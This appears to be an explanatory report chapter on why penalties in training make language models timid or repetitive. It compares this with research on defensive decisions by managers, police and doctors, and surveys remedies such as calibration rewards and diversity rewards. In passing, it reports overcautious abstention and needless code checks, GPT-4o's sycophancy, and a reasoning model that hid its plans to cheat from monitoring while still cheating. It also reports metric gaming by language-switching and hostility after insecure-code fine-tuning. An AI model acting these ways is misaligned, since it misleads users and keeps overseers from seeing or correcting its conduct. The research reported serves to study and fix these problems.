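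OpenAI had the same problem with a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the updated model also validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, which is the opposite of timid advice. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users can penalize an honest objection with a thumbs-down as easily as they can penalize a mistake.

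## Do organisations that punish mistakes show the same pattern?

Many people believe that workers who fear blame protect themselves instead of doing their best work, which resembles the idea that harsh penalties make language models timid. Economists and psychologists have tested the belief about workers on managers, police officers, doctors, nurses and scientists. The results broadly support it, but some of the effects are modest, and people can play safe by doing more as well as by doing less.

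### Managers who choose the second-best option

A defensive decision is one made to protect the decision-maker from blame, rather than because it is best for the people it is meant to serve. For example, a manager might hire consultants to endorse a plan that is already settled, so that the manager can blame them if it fails. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

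The managers also described how their teams treated failure, for example whether the team first responded to an error by looking for the person responsible. Managers whose teams treated failure more constructively reported fewer defensive decisions. The correlation was −0.31, so how teams treated failure accounts for about a tenth of the variation in defensive decisions.

The study's main weakness is that the same people supplied both measures at the same time. A manager who makes many defensive decisions may excuse them by describing the team as quick to blame. Artinger and colleagues suspected that managers also used politics as an excuse. Managers often named it as a cause of defensive decisions, but those whose work was directly influenced by elected politicians reported no more of these decisions than other managers did.

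Formal punishment played a small part in the examples managers gave. About 35% of the examples involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% involved giving in to superiors. One manager avoided a confrontation by not moving a senior colleague who was harming the team, and some of the team's services then stalled for 16 months.

A later experiment offers better evidence about cause. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. The managers made more defensive decisions when psychological safety was low, meaning that people did not feel safe admitting mistakes, and the leader also lacked authenticity. An authentic leader made up for low psychological safety. The managers were responding to scenarios, though, and might act differently when their own jobs were at stake.

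### Los Angeles police after 1998

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) is a rare case in which oversight tightened and then loosened. In 1998, after a scandal over crimes by officers in an anti-gang squad, the department began to investigate every complaint from the public. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department had removed an average of 13 officers a year for misconduct, but it dismissed 60 in 1998. By late 2002 the backlog was so large that the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous.

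*Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) compares arrests with recorded crimes throughout this period. The title is what officers call driving past trouble without stopping. For comparison, the paper uses the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices neighbouring areas and did not change its oversight.

| Measure | 1998 to 2002 | 2002 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| LAPD arrests per crime, all crimes | Fell 40% | Returned to the 1998 level |
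| LAPD arrests per crime, serious crimes | Fell 29% | Recovered about half of the loss |
| LAPD narcotics arrests | Fell about 45% | Recovered fully |
| Sheriff's Department arrests per crime, all crimes | Varied by no more than 4% | Varied by no more than 4% |

Prendergast's model explains how such a reform can discourage good policing as well as bad. An officer who sees a possible crime can ignore it, deal with it lawfully or use excessive force. An officer who intends to act lawfully may still end up punished, because the encounter gets out of hand or an investigation reaches the wrong conclusion. In simplified form, that officer will deal with the crime only if

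g + vΔ > aΔ

Here g is what the officer gains from acting, Δ is the penalty, a is the chance of punishment after acting with lawful intent, and v is the chance of punishment for ignoring the crime. Suppose g is 1 and a is 2%. If nobody punishes inaction, the officer stops acting once the penalty exceeds 50. If the chance of punishment for inaction is 1%, that limit doubles to 100. If it is 2%, the penalties cancel and the officer keeps acting however large they are. The penalty's size therefore matters only because the two risks are unequal.

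Suspects in Los Angeles seem to have been much more able than victims to complain about officers. Suspects knew what an officer had done to them, while victims rarely knew whether an officer had investigated properly. In the first quarter of 2005, only 9 of the 71 complaints that the department upheld for neglect of duty concerned a failure to investigate. These detailed records begin after the strict period, so Prendergast has to infer that victims had equally little influence earlier.

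The strict rules had probably restrained misconduct as well as useful work such as arrests, because the LAPD's use of force per serious crime rose by more than a third after oversight loosened. The earlier wedding-toast example had the same result when the model could only partly tell good jokes from bad. Homicides rose 49% in the LAPD's area between 1998 and 2002 and did not change in the sheriff's area. But homicides had been falling faster in the LAPD's area before 1998, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to the reform.

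The size of the effect is also uncertain. Arrest data begin only in 1997, and the scandal itself may have changed how officers and the public behaved. The change in 2002 is better evidence because the department did not publicise it. Prendergast compared individual stations on serious crimes, excluding aggravated assault. From 1999 to 2002, arrests per crime fell by about 26% when each type of crime had equal weight, including rare ones such as homicide, but by only 12% when each individual crime had equal weight.

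### Doctors whom patients cannot sue

For doctors, the safe choice is often to do more, because a missed disease may lead to a lawsuit, while few patients sue over an unnecessary scan. The effect of this threat on care is difficult to measure because most patients in a given place have the same right to sue.

The US military's health system is an exception because active-duty personnel cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their families and retired personnel can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared these groups using records from 2003 to 2013, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They took the difference between on-base and off-base hospital care for active-duty patients and subtracted the same difference for patients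 who could sue in both places. Their second test used closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

Both methods gave about the same result. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less care and 22% fewer diagnostic tests. The researchers found no sign that these patients had worse outcomes, although they could not rule it out. The published version, *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019), calls the evidence for the 5% reduction suggestive. The figure may not apply elsewhere, because military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary and active-duty patients are healthier than the general population.

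Doctors' own reports suggest a much larger effect than this estimate. Artinger and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which 93% of doctors reported some defensive practice, and an estimate that it accounts for 30% of American health spending. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* gives an estimate of 3–4% and notes that studies of changes in state liability law have produced inconsistent results. Nearly every doctor could order an occasional unnecessary test without changing total spending much. Users' reports that a model "always" hedges may likewise overstate how much it hedges.

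### Errors that nobody reports

Punishment can also reduce the number of errors people admit without reducing the number they make. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, came across this problem while studying drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, better-led units had more detected errors, although she had expected them to make fewer. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and correlated at 0.74 with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching.

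Edmondson's explanation was that staff in well-led units were more willing to report errors. The way investigators found each error supports this. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, while errors that investigators also found in patients' charts correlated at only 0.31, too weak to be reliable with eight units. A second researcher, who had not seen the error data, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who was "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

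The study does not show that open units were safer. Edmondson could not separate the errors staff made from the errors somebody detected, and a sample of eight units is very small. But reports can miss most errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* describes a comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, in which independent reviewers found 1,000 errors for every one that staff had reported. A punitive manager who looked only at reports would see a low number and might conclude that punishment was working.

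### Tolerating early failure

None of these studies measured originality, which is what people miss most when they call a model's writing dull. Economists treat originality as a choice between exploiting a familiar method and exploring a new one. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who makes this choice twice. The familiar method has a known chance of success. The new one is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, the worker learns that it is probably better and can use it again.

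Suppose the familiar method works 50% of the time, and the new method, once it has succeeded, can be expected to work 80% of the time. A worker who tries the new method and fails goes back to the familiar one. If q is the new method's initial chance of success, the expected number of successes over two rounds is

q + 0.8q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 1.3q

The familiar method gives one success on average, so the new method is worth trying if q is above 38%. A worker can reasonably accept worse odds in the first round because of what a success would reveal. But the worker's pay may change the threshold. The table applies the same numbers to four pay rules and leaves out the effort of working.

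| How the worker is paid | The new method pays if its initial chance is above |
|---|---|
| For success in either round | 38% |
| For success in either round, with dismissal after an early failure | 42% |
| For success in the second round only | 0% |
| For success in the second round only, with dismissal after an early failure | 31% |

A worker paid only for later success loses nothing by failing early, so they will try almost anything. In this example, that leads to too much experimentation, since the employer would prefer the familiar method whenever q is below 38%. In Manso's full model, the worker can also avoid effort, and the contract that best motivates exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. The threat of dismissal has an ambiguous effect in that model because it discourages both experiments and idleness.

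The size of the penalty for failure does not affect the 38% threshold. If each failure loses ten points and the familiar method fails half the time, the worker faces that penalty with either method, so the ranking of the two stays the same. A harsher penalty favours the familiar method only if that method avoids the penalty, as it would if managers excused failures by people who followed the usual procedure.

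*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas with a computer game in which people ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a decent recipe for the business district. A much better strategy was to sell at the school with a different recipe, but finding it usually meant accepting some poor results first. Ederer and Manso randomly assigned players to five pay schemes.

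| Pay scheme | Share who ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round ten if early profits are low | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment if the game ends early | 65% |

The threat of early termination removed almost all the benefit of tolerating failure, and the compensation payment restored part of it. Ederer and Manso note that this depended crucially on a profit target that people could reach without exploring. If the old recipe had also missed the target, the threat would have given people much less reason to keep it.

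The lowest score came from a scheme with no threat, which paid people half of all profits. They lost income whenever an experiment did worse than the old recipe, so many spent their time adjusting that recipe. Rewards for immediate results can therefore discourage exploration without any explicit punishment. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in reward-only training, where reinforcing answers that had already worked reduced the range of problems a model could solve.

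The game lasted about an hour, paid about $24 and was designed to make exploring worthwhile. Scientific careers provide a more realistic test. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute gives scientists long-term, flexible support and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles, defined goals and less forgiving renewal rules. The NIH group consisted of winners of other prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, as Slate explains.

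MIT News reports that the Howard Hughes scientists produced about twice as many highly influential papers and moved into newer lines of research. They also published more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Tolerance of failure therefore seems to have widened the range of results in both directions, as we would expect if scientists took more risks. But the institute chose its scientists for their promise, and statistical matching may not remove that advantage. Its support also differs from an NIH grant in money and prestige, so the study cannot isolate the effect of tolerating failure.

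### Accountability that improves judgement

In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that having to answer for a decision can make people think more carefully and self-critically rather than defensively, but only under particular conditions. Before forming an opinion, people need to know that they will have to justify it, and they should not know which conclusion their audience prefers. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, and judge how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

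People tend to move towards their audience's view when they know it, and to defend what they did when they have already committed themselves. Artinger and colleagues recommend rewarding a good process instead of a good outcome, because even a sound decision can fail.

Preference training meets some of these conditions and not others. Raters may care about accuracy, but training gradually reveals their tastes to the model, and people start to conform when they learn what their audience likes. The sycophancy described in the previous section fits that pattern. In RLVR, a program checks the answers, so there are no rater's tastes to conform to, but the program usually scores only the outcome. This is less unfair to a model than to a manager, because training averages over many answers, while a manager may take a particular gamble only once and lose through bad luck.

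### How far does the comparison carry over to models?

The clearest similarity is that punishing only one kind of error makes any choice that avoids it more attractive, even if that choice leads to a different error that nobody counts.

| Setting | Error with a heavy penalty | Error with little or no penalty | What becomes safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles police | Conduct that leads to a complaint | Ignoring a crime | Driving past |
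| Doctors | Missing a disease | Ordering an unnecessary test | Another test |
| Lemonade stand with a profit target | Low early profits | Never finding the best location | The old recipe |
| Model trained at λ = 20 | A wrong answer | Leaving a solvable puzzle unanswered | "I don't know" |

The behaviour that becomes safer is different in each row, so workplace research doesn't predict that a penalized model will hedge specifically. A police officer's inaction resembles abstention or refusal. A doctor's extra test is more like a paragraph of warnings added to a good answer. The lemonade sellers who kept the old recipe resemble a model that returns to stock phrases. A model should learn whichever of these behaviours its training doesn't penalize.

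Penalties take effect very differently in people and in models. People respond to what they know and expect, so news of a few severe cases can make thousands of them cautious, including many who have never faced a complaint. In the two years after 1998, the LAPD dismissed 113 officers, about 1% of the force, yet in a 1999 survey 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake. A penalty changes a model in training only through the answers that the model or the training data supplies. In the experiments described earlier, penalties stated in prompts had little effect on models, even though the same kind of penalty changed them greatly in training.

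Fear can also make people more cautious than the average result would justify. Losing a career is hard to undo, so an officer may avoid a small chance of dismissal even when acting would be better on average. Standard reinforcement learning is designed to maximise average reward and gives no extra weight to catastrophe. When a model becomes more cautious than its reward justifies, as in the puzzle experiment at λ = 20, something else must explain it. In the trivia experiments by Che and colleagues, for instance, losses on hard questions spread to easy ones because both depended on the same parameters.

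Many LAPD officers resigned rather than face an investigation, so part of the change in arrests may reflect who stayed in the job. Model experiments avoid this problem because researchers can start every run from an identical copy of the model and change only the penalty. They therefore isolate the penalty's effect better than almost any workplace study, although they cover a much narrower range of behaviour.

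Organisations may also recover more easily than models when penalties are relaxed. When the LAPD relaxed its rules, officers began making arrests again because they had kept their skills and still encountered crimes. A model that answers "I don't know" every time stops learning under GRPO, so reducing the penalty would have no effect until the model happened to attempt an answer.

The difference between organisations and models is easiest to overstate when it comes to hiding errors. A model can't conceal a wrong number from a program that checks it, but a rater who sees only the text can miss a mistake in a vague answer. OpenAI researchers found a closer parallel in 2025, when they penalized a reasoning model for revealing plans to cheat on programming tasks in its written reasoning. The model learned to leave the plans out and often went on cheating. This happened without any fear of a manager,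 because training had penalized visible signs of cheating more reliably than the cheating itself. A developer who counted only the cheating revealed in the reasoning would have undercounted it, as a hospital does when it counts only reported errors.

### Could punishment give a model an anxious character?

More speculatively, punished models might behave like punished people because they learn from human writing, which contains many examples of how frightened or frequently criticised people express themselves. If training repeatedly punishes a model's errors, the model might become more likely to write like such a person. It would then apologise, hedge and avoid risks even in tasks where training had never rewarded this.

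Anthropic addresses a related concern in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. The document says that Claude's sense of security should not depend on approval, performance or avoiding mistakes, and that Claude should take responsibility for errors without excessive anxiety or perfectionism. It also warns that training Claude to follow a rigid rule, such as always recommending professional help even when that does not serve the user, might lead Claude to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person it is helping. Covering itself in this way is almost exactly what Artinger and colleagues mean by a defensive decision. The passage explains Anthropic's approach to training and does not report an experiment.

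Programmers have noticed behaviour in language models that looks like anxiety. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained, partly in jest, that models fill their code with checks for events that would almost never happen. He said reinforcement learning seemed to have left them terrified of exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program.

Ordinary incentives could explain such code. A program that crashes on one unusual input may fail an automatic test and earn nothing, while a program with ten unnecessary checks usually loses no points. A model trained on those tests would learn to add checks whether or not it had anything like an anxious character. The checks resemble the doctors' extra tests, and the remedy would be to penalise unnecessary checks too.

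If incentives explain the caution, it should appear mainly in tasks where it improved the score during training, or in similar ones. If training has changed the model's character, the caution should also appear in unrelated tasks. For example, a model penalized only for wrong answers in mathematics should also be cautious when writing a wedding toast.

Narrow training can have broad effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code. But that training used imitation, not penalties, and the resulting character was malicious rather than anxious.

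No published experiment appears to have varied the harshness of penalties and looked for anxious behaviour in unrelated tasks. The closest results give little support to the idea that harsher penalties cause it. Wei and colleagues used imitation to teach a model to say "I don't know" to factual questions, and it became overcautious in school mathematics too, but the model they trained with rewards and penalties did not. The Mistral model that began to describe itself as risk-averse after ethical tuning had also learned from example answers. In both cases, the caution that spread came from imitating cautious text, without any punishment for mistakes.

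## Can errors be penalised without making answers dull?

Researchers can test why a model is timid or repetitive by changing one part of its feedback and training it again. If candour or variety returns, that part was probably contributing, though a new reward can also offset a problem that the old one did not cause. The best tests therefore keep everything else the same. Safe completions reduced unhelpful replies in such a test, and verbalized sampling recovered some variety without retraining. Other remedies change how training treats errors, abstentions or repeated answers.

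### Scoring confidence as well as answers

Under the three-valued reward, a model can escape the penalty for errors by saying nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, removed that escape. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), makes the model answer every question and state a probability q that its answer is right. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

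where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts. An error stated with 95% confidence loses 0.90 points, while the same error stated with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Squared error if right | Squared error if wrong | Expected squared error | Average reward |
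|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

If a model states confidence q and its true chance of being right is p, its expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². This is smallest when q equals p, so the model gets the most reward by stating its confidence honestly. Leng and colleagues' linear adjustment has no such minimum.

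A model could also get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The correctness term removes the incentive to do this. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct averages p² points, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always scores higher on average. A logarithmic rule in place of the Brier score would not guarantee this. An honest answer at 50% confidence would average −0.19 points, while the deliberately wrong answer would score 0.

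Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, after removing some of the passages needed for the answers. They trained other copies on mathematics. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Maths: right | Maths: calibration error |
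|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

Calibration improved greatly, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. RLCR also made confidence more informative. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, rose from 50% to 69%. Low calibration error alone would not show this, because a model that gave every answer 62% confidence would also have a low error on HotpotQA.

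Some of the benefit carried over to subjects outside the training data. After training on HotpotQA, the calibration error on six other tests was 0.21, which is still large but well below the 0.46 after ordinary training. A short stage of imitation before the mathematics training improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%.

RLCR also makes answers longer. The model wrote an average of 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, compared with 92 after ordinary training, mostly because it analysed its own uncertainty. Telling it to skip this analysis cut the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error to 0.09. RLCR changes the confidence a model states, which is the useful part of hedging, but the researchers did not measure whether the prose became more or less cautious.

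Che and colleagues tested the cause more directly. Their error penalty had led a small model to abstain on trivia questions it could answer. They then trained the model on the same mix of questions without the option to abstain, scoring both its answers and its confidence. After training, they used a confidence threshold to decide which answers to show. The share of questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Errors were still penalised, so the model seems to have abstained too often because doing so during training let it avoid the penalty.

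The researchers got that result by reading the model's confidence from its internal state with a simple linear probe, so written confidence might work less well. They also gave correctness twice the weight of the Brier score. With RLCR's equal weights, the average reward of p² is almost flat near zero, so it barely rises when a model improves on questions it nearly always fails.

Having a model state its confidence is not always the better choice. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports that models trained with Reinforced Hesitation scored higher than an RLCR-style model whenever errors lost points, especially at high penalties.

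### One model for many penalties

A user who knows how serious an error would be could instead tell the model how accurate to be. He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow a target accuracy stated in the prompt, in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. Earlier attempts had produced models that barely responded to the stated target or penalty.

The researchers traced one such failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which often cancels the size of the penalty, so they removed the division. Without it, very large penalties can dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. They therefore gradually shrank all the rewards for high targets during training. By the end, a 90% target gave 0.1 points for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one, which leaves the confidence threshold unchanged.

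Restoring the division made the model again abstain about equally often at every target, so the division was contributing to the failure. It may not explain every case, because *Honesty over Accuracy* used a version of GRPO without the division, at least for its logic puzzles, and its all-purpose model still responded weakly.

As the accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. On competition mathematics, raising a low target removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones. On obscure facts, where the model could get only 5% right if it had to answer every question, it did worse than a model that never answers.

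When the model had to answer every question, the method lowered its accuracy only slightly, to 57.4% across eight tests, compared with 58.2% after ordinary training. RLCR also scored 57.4%, which supports the claim that scoring a model's confidence does little harm to accuracy. But the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so a user could not set a finer threshold.

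### Charging for needless abstention

If a model abstains too often, deducting points for every abstention would have the same effect as lowering the error penalty. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" loses 1 and an error loses 3, the gaps between the scores are equal, as they are at λ = 1. To discourage only needless abstention, training has to identify the questions that the model could have answered.

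In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) used labels to score answerable and unanswerable questions differently. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 70% answerable questions and 30% unanswerable ones, such as a problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. On unanswerable questions, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for identifying what was missing. On answerable questions, it earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the researchers varied the penalty for "I don't know".

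| Charge for needless "I don't know" | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

With no penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined 36% of them, even though it lost nothing for getting them wrong. This makes sense if it couldn't always tell which questions were answerable. Suppose a question has a 30% chance of being unanswerable, and the model has a 40% chance of solving it if it is answerable. Answering earns 0.28 points on average, while abstaining earns at most 0.30. A 1-point penalty for declining an answerable question lowers that maximum to −0.40.

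The full penalty reduced needless abstention by 16 percentage points and raised correct answers by 11. But the share of unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined fell by 14 points. The reward also encouraged guessing, because a wrong answer to an answerable question scored better than "I don't know".

*TIAR* penalises both wrong answers and unnecessary abstention. It uses a sliding reward for abstaining, which turns negative on questions that the model usually solves. Che and colleagues count TIAR among the methods that have reduced false answers without causing excessive refusal, but its error penalty is mild. *Honesty over Accuracy* leaves a penalty for unnecessary abstention to future work.

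### Rewarding good answers that differ

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Darling, a method that, unlike those above, rewards a model for writing a second good story that differs from the first.

The model writes eight answers to the same prompt, and a reward model scores the quality of each. A separate classifier compares the answers in pairs and groups those that mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Darling multiplies each answer's quality score by its diversity score, subtracts the average result for the eight answers, and makes answers that score above that average more likely.

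Here is how it would treat four wedding toasts, of which A and B tell the same joke.

| Toast | Quality | Diversity | Product | Push from quality alone | Push from Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| D | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.35 |

Toast C is slightly weaker than A and B, but training raises its probability the most because it is different. Toast D is just as unusual but becomes less likely because it is bad. The multiplication works only if quality scores are positive, because with negative scores, repeating a bad answer would reduce its penalty.

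Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests from real users, with and without the diversity score, and used language models to judge the quality of the results.

| Model and training | Distinct answers per prompt | Win rate on general requests | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
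| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| 70 billion parameters, before | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| Quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1261 |
| Darling | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1531 |

Training the smaller model on quality alone removed more than half of its variety. Darling, which also rewards diversity, prevented that loss and improved quality further. Darling also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but making only that change to quality-only training raised the number of distinct answers just from 2.08 to 2.28, so most of the gain in variety came from the diversity score. This doesn't prove that a missing reward for variety caused the original loss, since a large enough bonus for variety could offset almost any cause.

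The smaller model's biggest advantages in creative writing were originality and avoiding clichés. This is some of the only evidence that changing the reward can make prose less dull, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the judging and human readers might disagree.

One published example also shows a drawback. A user asked for a single suggestion of where to shop for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter model originally answered "Amazon" in all four attempts. After training with Darling, it named three different shops in four attempts, but added a long justification each time.

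In mathematics, Darling rewards only correct solutions, because a wrong answer has a quality of 0, which makes the product 0. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised the average single-attempt score on four competitions by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 1.9 for a 14-billion-parameter one. With 128 attempts per problem, the gains were 7.6 and 10.2 points, so variety improved along with accuracy.

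The main drawback is that developers have to train the classifier and run it on every group of answers. To train it, Li and colleagues needed human judgements for ordinary requests and a large language model's judgements for mathematics. Darling also won slightly less often than quality-only training on a set of hard prompts (31.1% compared with 33.9%), though the difference was within the margin of error.

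The researchers also tried a measure of variety that takes less compute, counting new four-word sequences instead of comparing meanings. The mathematics model often exploited it by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was, and its average single-attempt score fell below that of ordinary GRPO.

A penalty can also increase variety directly. DivPO, an earlier method based on DPO, prefers the most unusual of the good answers and rejects the least unusual answer. In the same comparison, the smaller model gave 4.34 distinct answers per prompt after DivPO and 2.08 after quality-only training, though its win rate was about five points lower with DivPO.

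### Correcting for an answer's popularity

Darling adds a second goal to training, alongside maximising average reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward itself, because training then reinforces a common answer more often than a rarer one that is just as good.

The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the share of answers in the group that are of the same kind. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 16 times, using the standard method 12 times and an unusual one 4 times. At one point per correct solution, ordinary training gives the standard method 12 points and the unusual one 4. After scaling, each standard solution earns 1.33 points and each unusual one earns 4, so both methods total 16.

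The researchers tested the method on problems whose valid answers they could list in full. The table shows the share of those answers the trained models found.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

In a simulated search for drug molecules, it also found 7,371 high-scoring molecules, compared with 5,695 for a leading existing method. These large gains from a small change to the reward support the view that training makes already common answers more common. But the paper's equations don't fully support its claim that collapse is inevitable and exponential when good answers earn equal rewards. How strongly training favours a good answer depends on how far its reward exceeds the average. That gap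 shrinks as wrong answers disappear, so the imbalance between good answers then grows much more slowly.

The correction adds almost no computing, but it changes what the model is trained to do. In theory, the model ends up giving each answer in proportion to its reward, so an answer worth half a point would appear half as often as one worth a full point. That would be worse for someone who wants the best answer every time. The theory also assumes that no reward is negative. Dividing a penalty by an answer's share of the model's output would punish rare mistakes more than common ones, so the method doesn't combine easily with harsh error penalties.

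It also depends on counting identical answers. With groups of four samples, it found only 17.6% of the valid answers on the causal diagrams, barely more than GRPO. If a model wrote 16 stories with different wording, each would count as unique and scaling would treat them all alike, even if they all featured a lighthouse keeper. Developers would need something like Darling's classifier to decide which stories are effectively the same.

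### How much variety is enough?

Both of these methods assume that more variety among good answers is better. When a model is supposed to represent a group of people, it can also have too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, a September 2026 study, compares models with a human target using the ratio

chance that two of the model's answers match / chance that two people's answers match

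A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, a higher ratio means it repeats itself too much, and a lower one means it is too varied.

The researchers took four small models already tuned as assistants and fine-tuned them on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this fine-tuning, three of the models typically repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was between 0.9 and 1.1 for every model and survey.

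Fine-tuning on smaller datasets could make matters worse. One Qwen model started close to the human level, but early fine-tuning raised its ratio on an American survey to 2.22 before further examples lowered it again.

For computer programs, the researchers compared how similar the solutions were in structure, since two programs rarely match exactly. Both Gemma models wrote less varied solutions than human programmers, and both Qwen models wrote more varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models closer to the human level of variety. Extra pressure towards variety would have moved the Qwen models further from it.

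The study also proves that a model that imitates its target closely enough must have about the right variety. The two matching chances can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the human and model distributions, so if the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 10 percentage points.

This remedy uses imitation alone, with no rewards or penalties, so a narrow model may have learned from the wrong examples or too few of them. Its main drawback is that the developer needs thousands of answers from the people the model should resemble. The model will also learn those people's mistakes and prejudices along with their variety.
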